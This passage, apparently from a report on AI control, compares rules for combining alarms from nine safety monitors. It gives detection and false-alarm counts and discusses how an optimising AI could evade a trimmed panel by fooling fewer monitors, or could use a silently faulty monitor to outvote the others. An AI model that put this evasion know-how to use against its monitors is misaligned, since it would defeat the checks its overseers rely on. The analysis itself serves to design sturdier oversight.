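|---|---|---|
| One (most alarmed report) | 96 | 86,000 |
| Two | 80 | 3,400 |
| Three (two reports trimmed) | 54 | 80 |
| Five (four reports trimmed) | 10 | almost none |

Reacting to any single alarm catches nearly every harmful action but produces about 900 false alarms for each real one. That may be acceptable if the response is an automatic check that uses little compute, but not if a person has to read every case. Requiring two alarms is a reasonable compromise here. The number required matters less when monitors make the same mistakes. If all nine monitors always agreed, every rule would catch 30 harmful actions and raise 10,000 false alarms.

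Optimisation strengthens the case for low alarm thresholds. A system that learns to avoid detection must evade all nine monitors if one alarm is enough, but only seven if the panel trims two reports and five if it trims four. Zhou's results suggest that detection can fail even if one alarm is enough, when the monitors share a weakness.

The rules also handle faulty monitors differently. A monitor that constantly raises alarms makes the one-alarm rule useless, while trimming removes its reports. A monitor with a planted fault that keeps it silent cannot suppress other monitors' alarms under the one-alarm rule, but under trimming it helps outvote the monitors that detected a problem. Constant false alarms are easier to notice than silence, so the first fault is easier to find and repair.

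Developers can also use trimming to calculate the grade but not to decide which alarms to act on. The algorithm already calculates how far each report is from the centre, so software can record the discarded reports and send the most alarming ones for a second check. To reduce false alarms, developers can set a stricter threshold for each monitor. If this lowered each monitor's detection rate from 30% to 20% and its false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1%, responding whenever any monitor raised an alarm would still catch 87 of the 100 harmful actions, with about 9,000 false alarms instead of 86,000.
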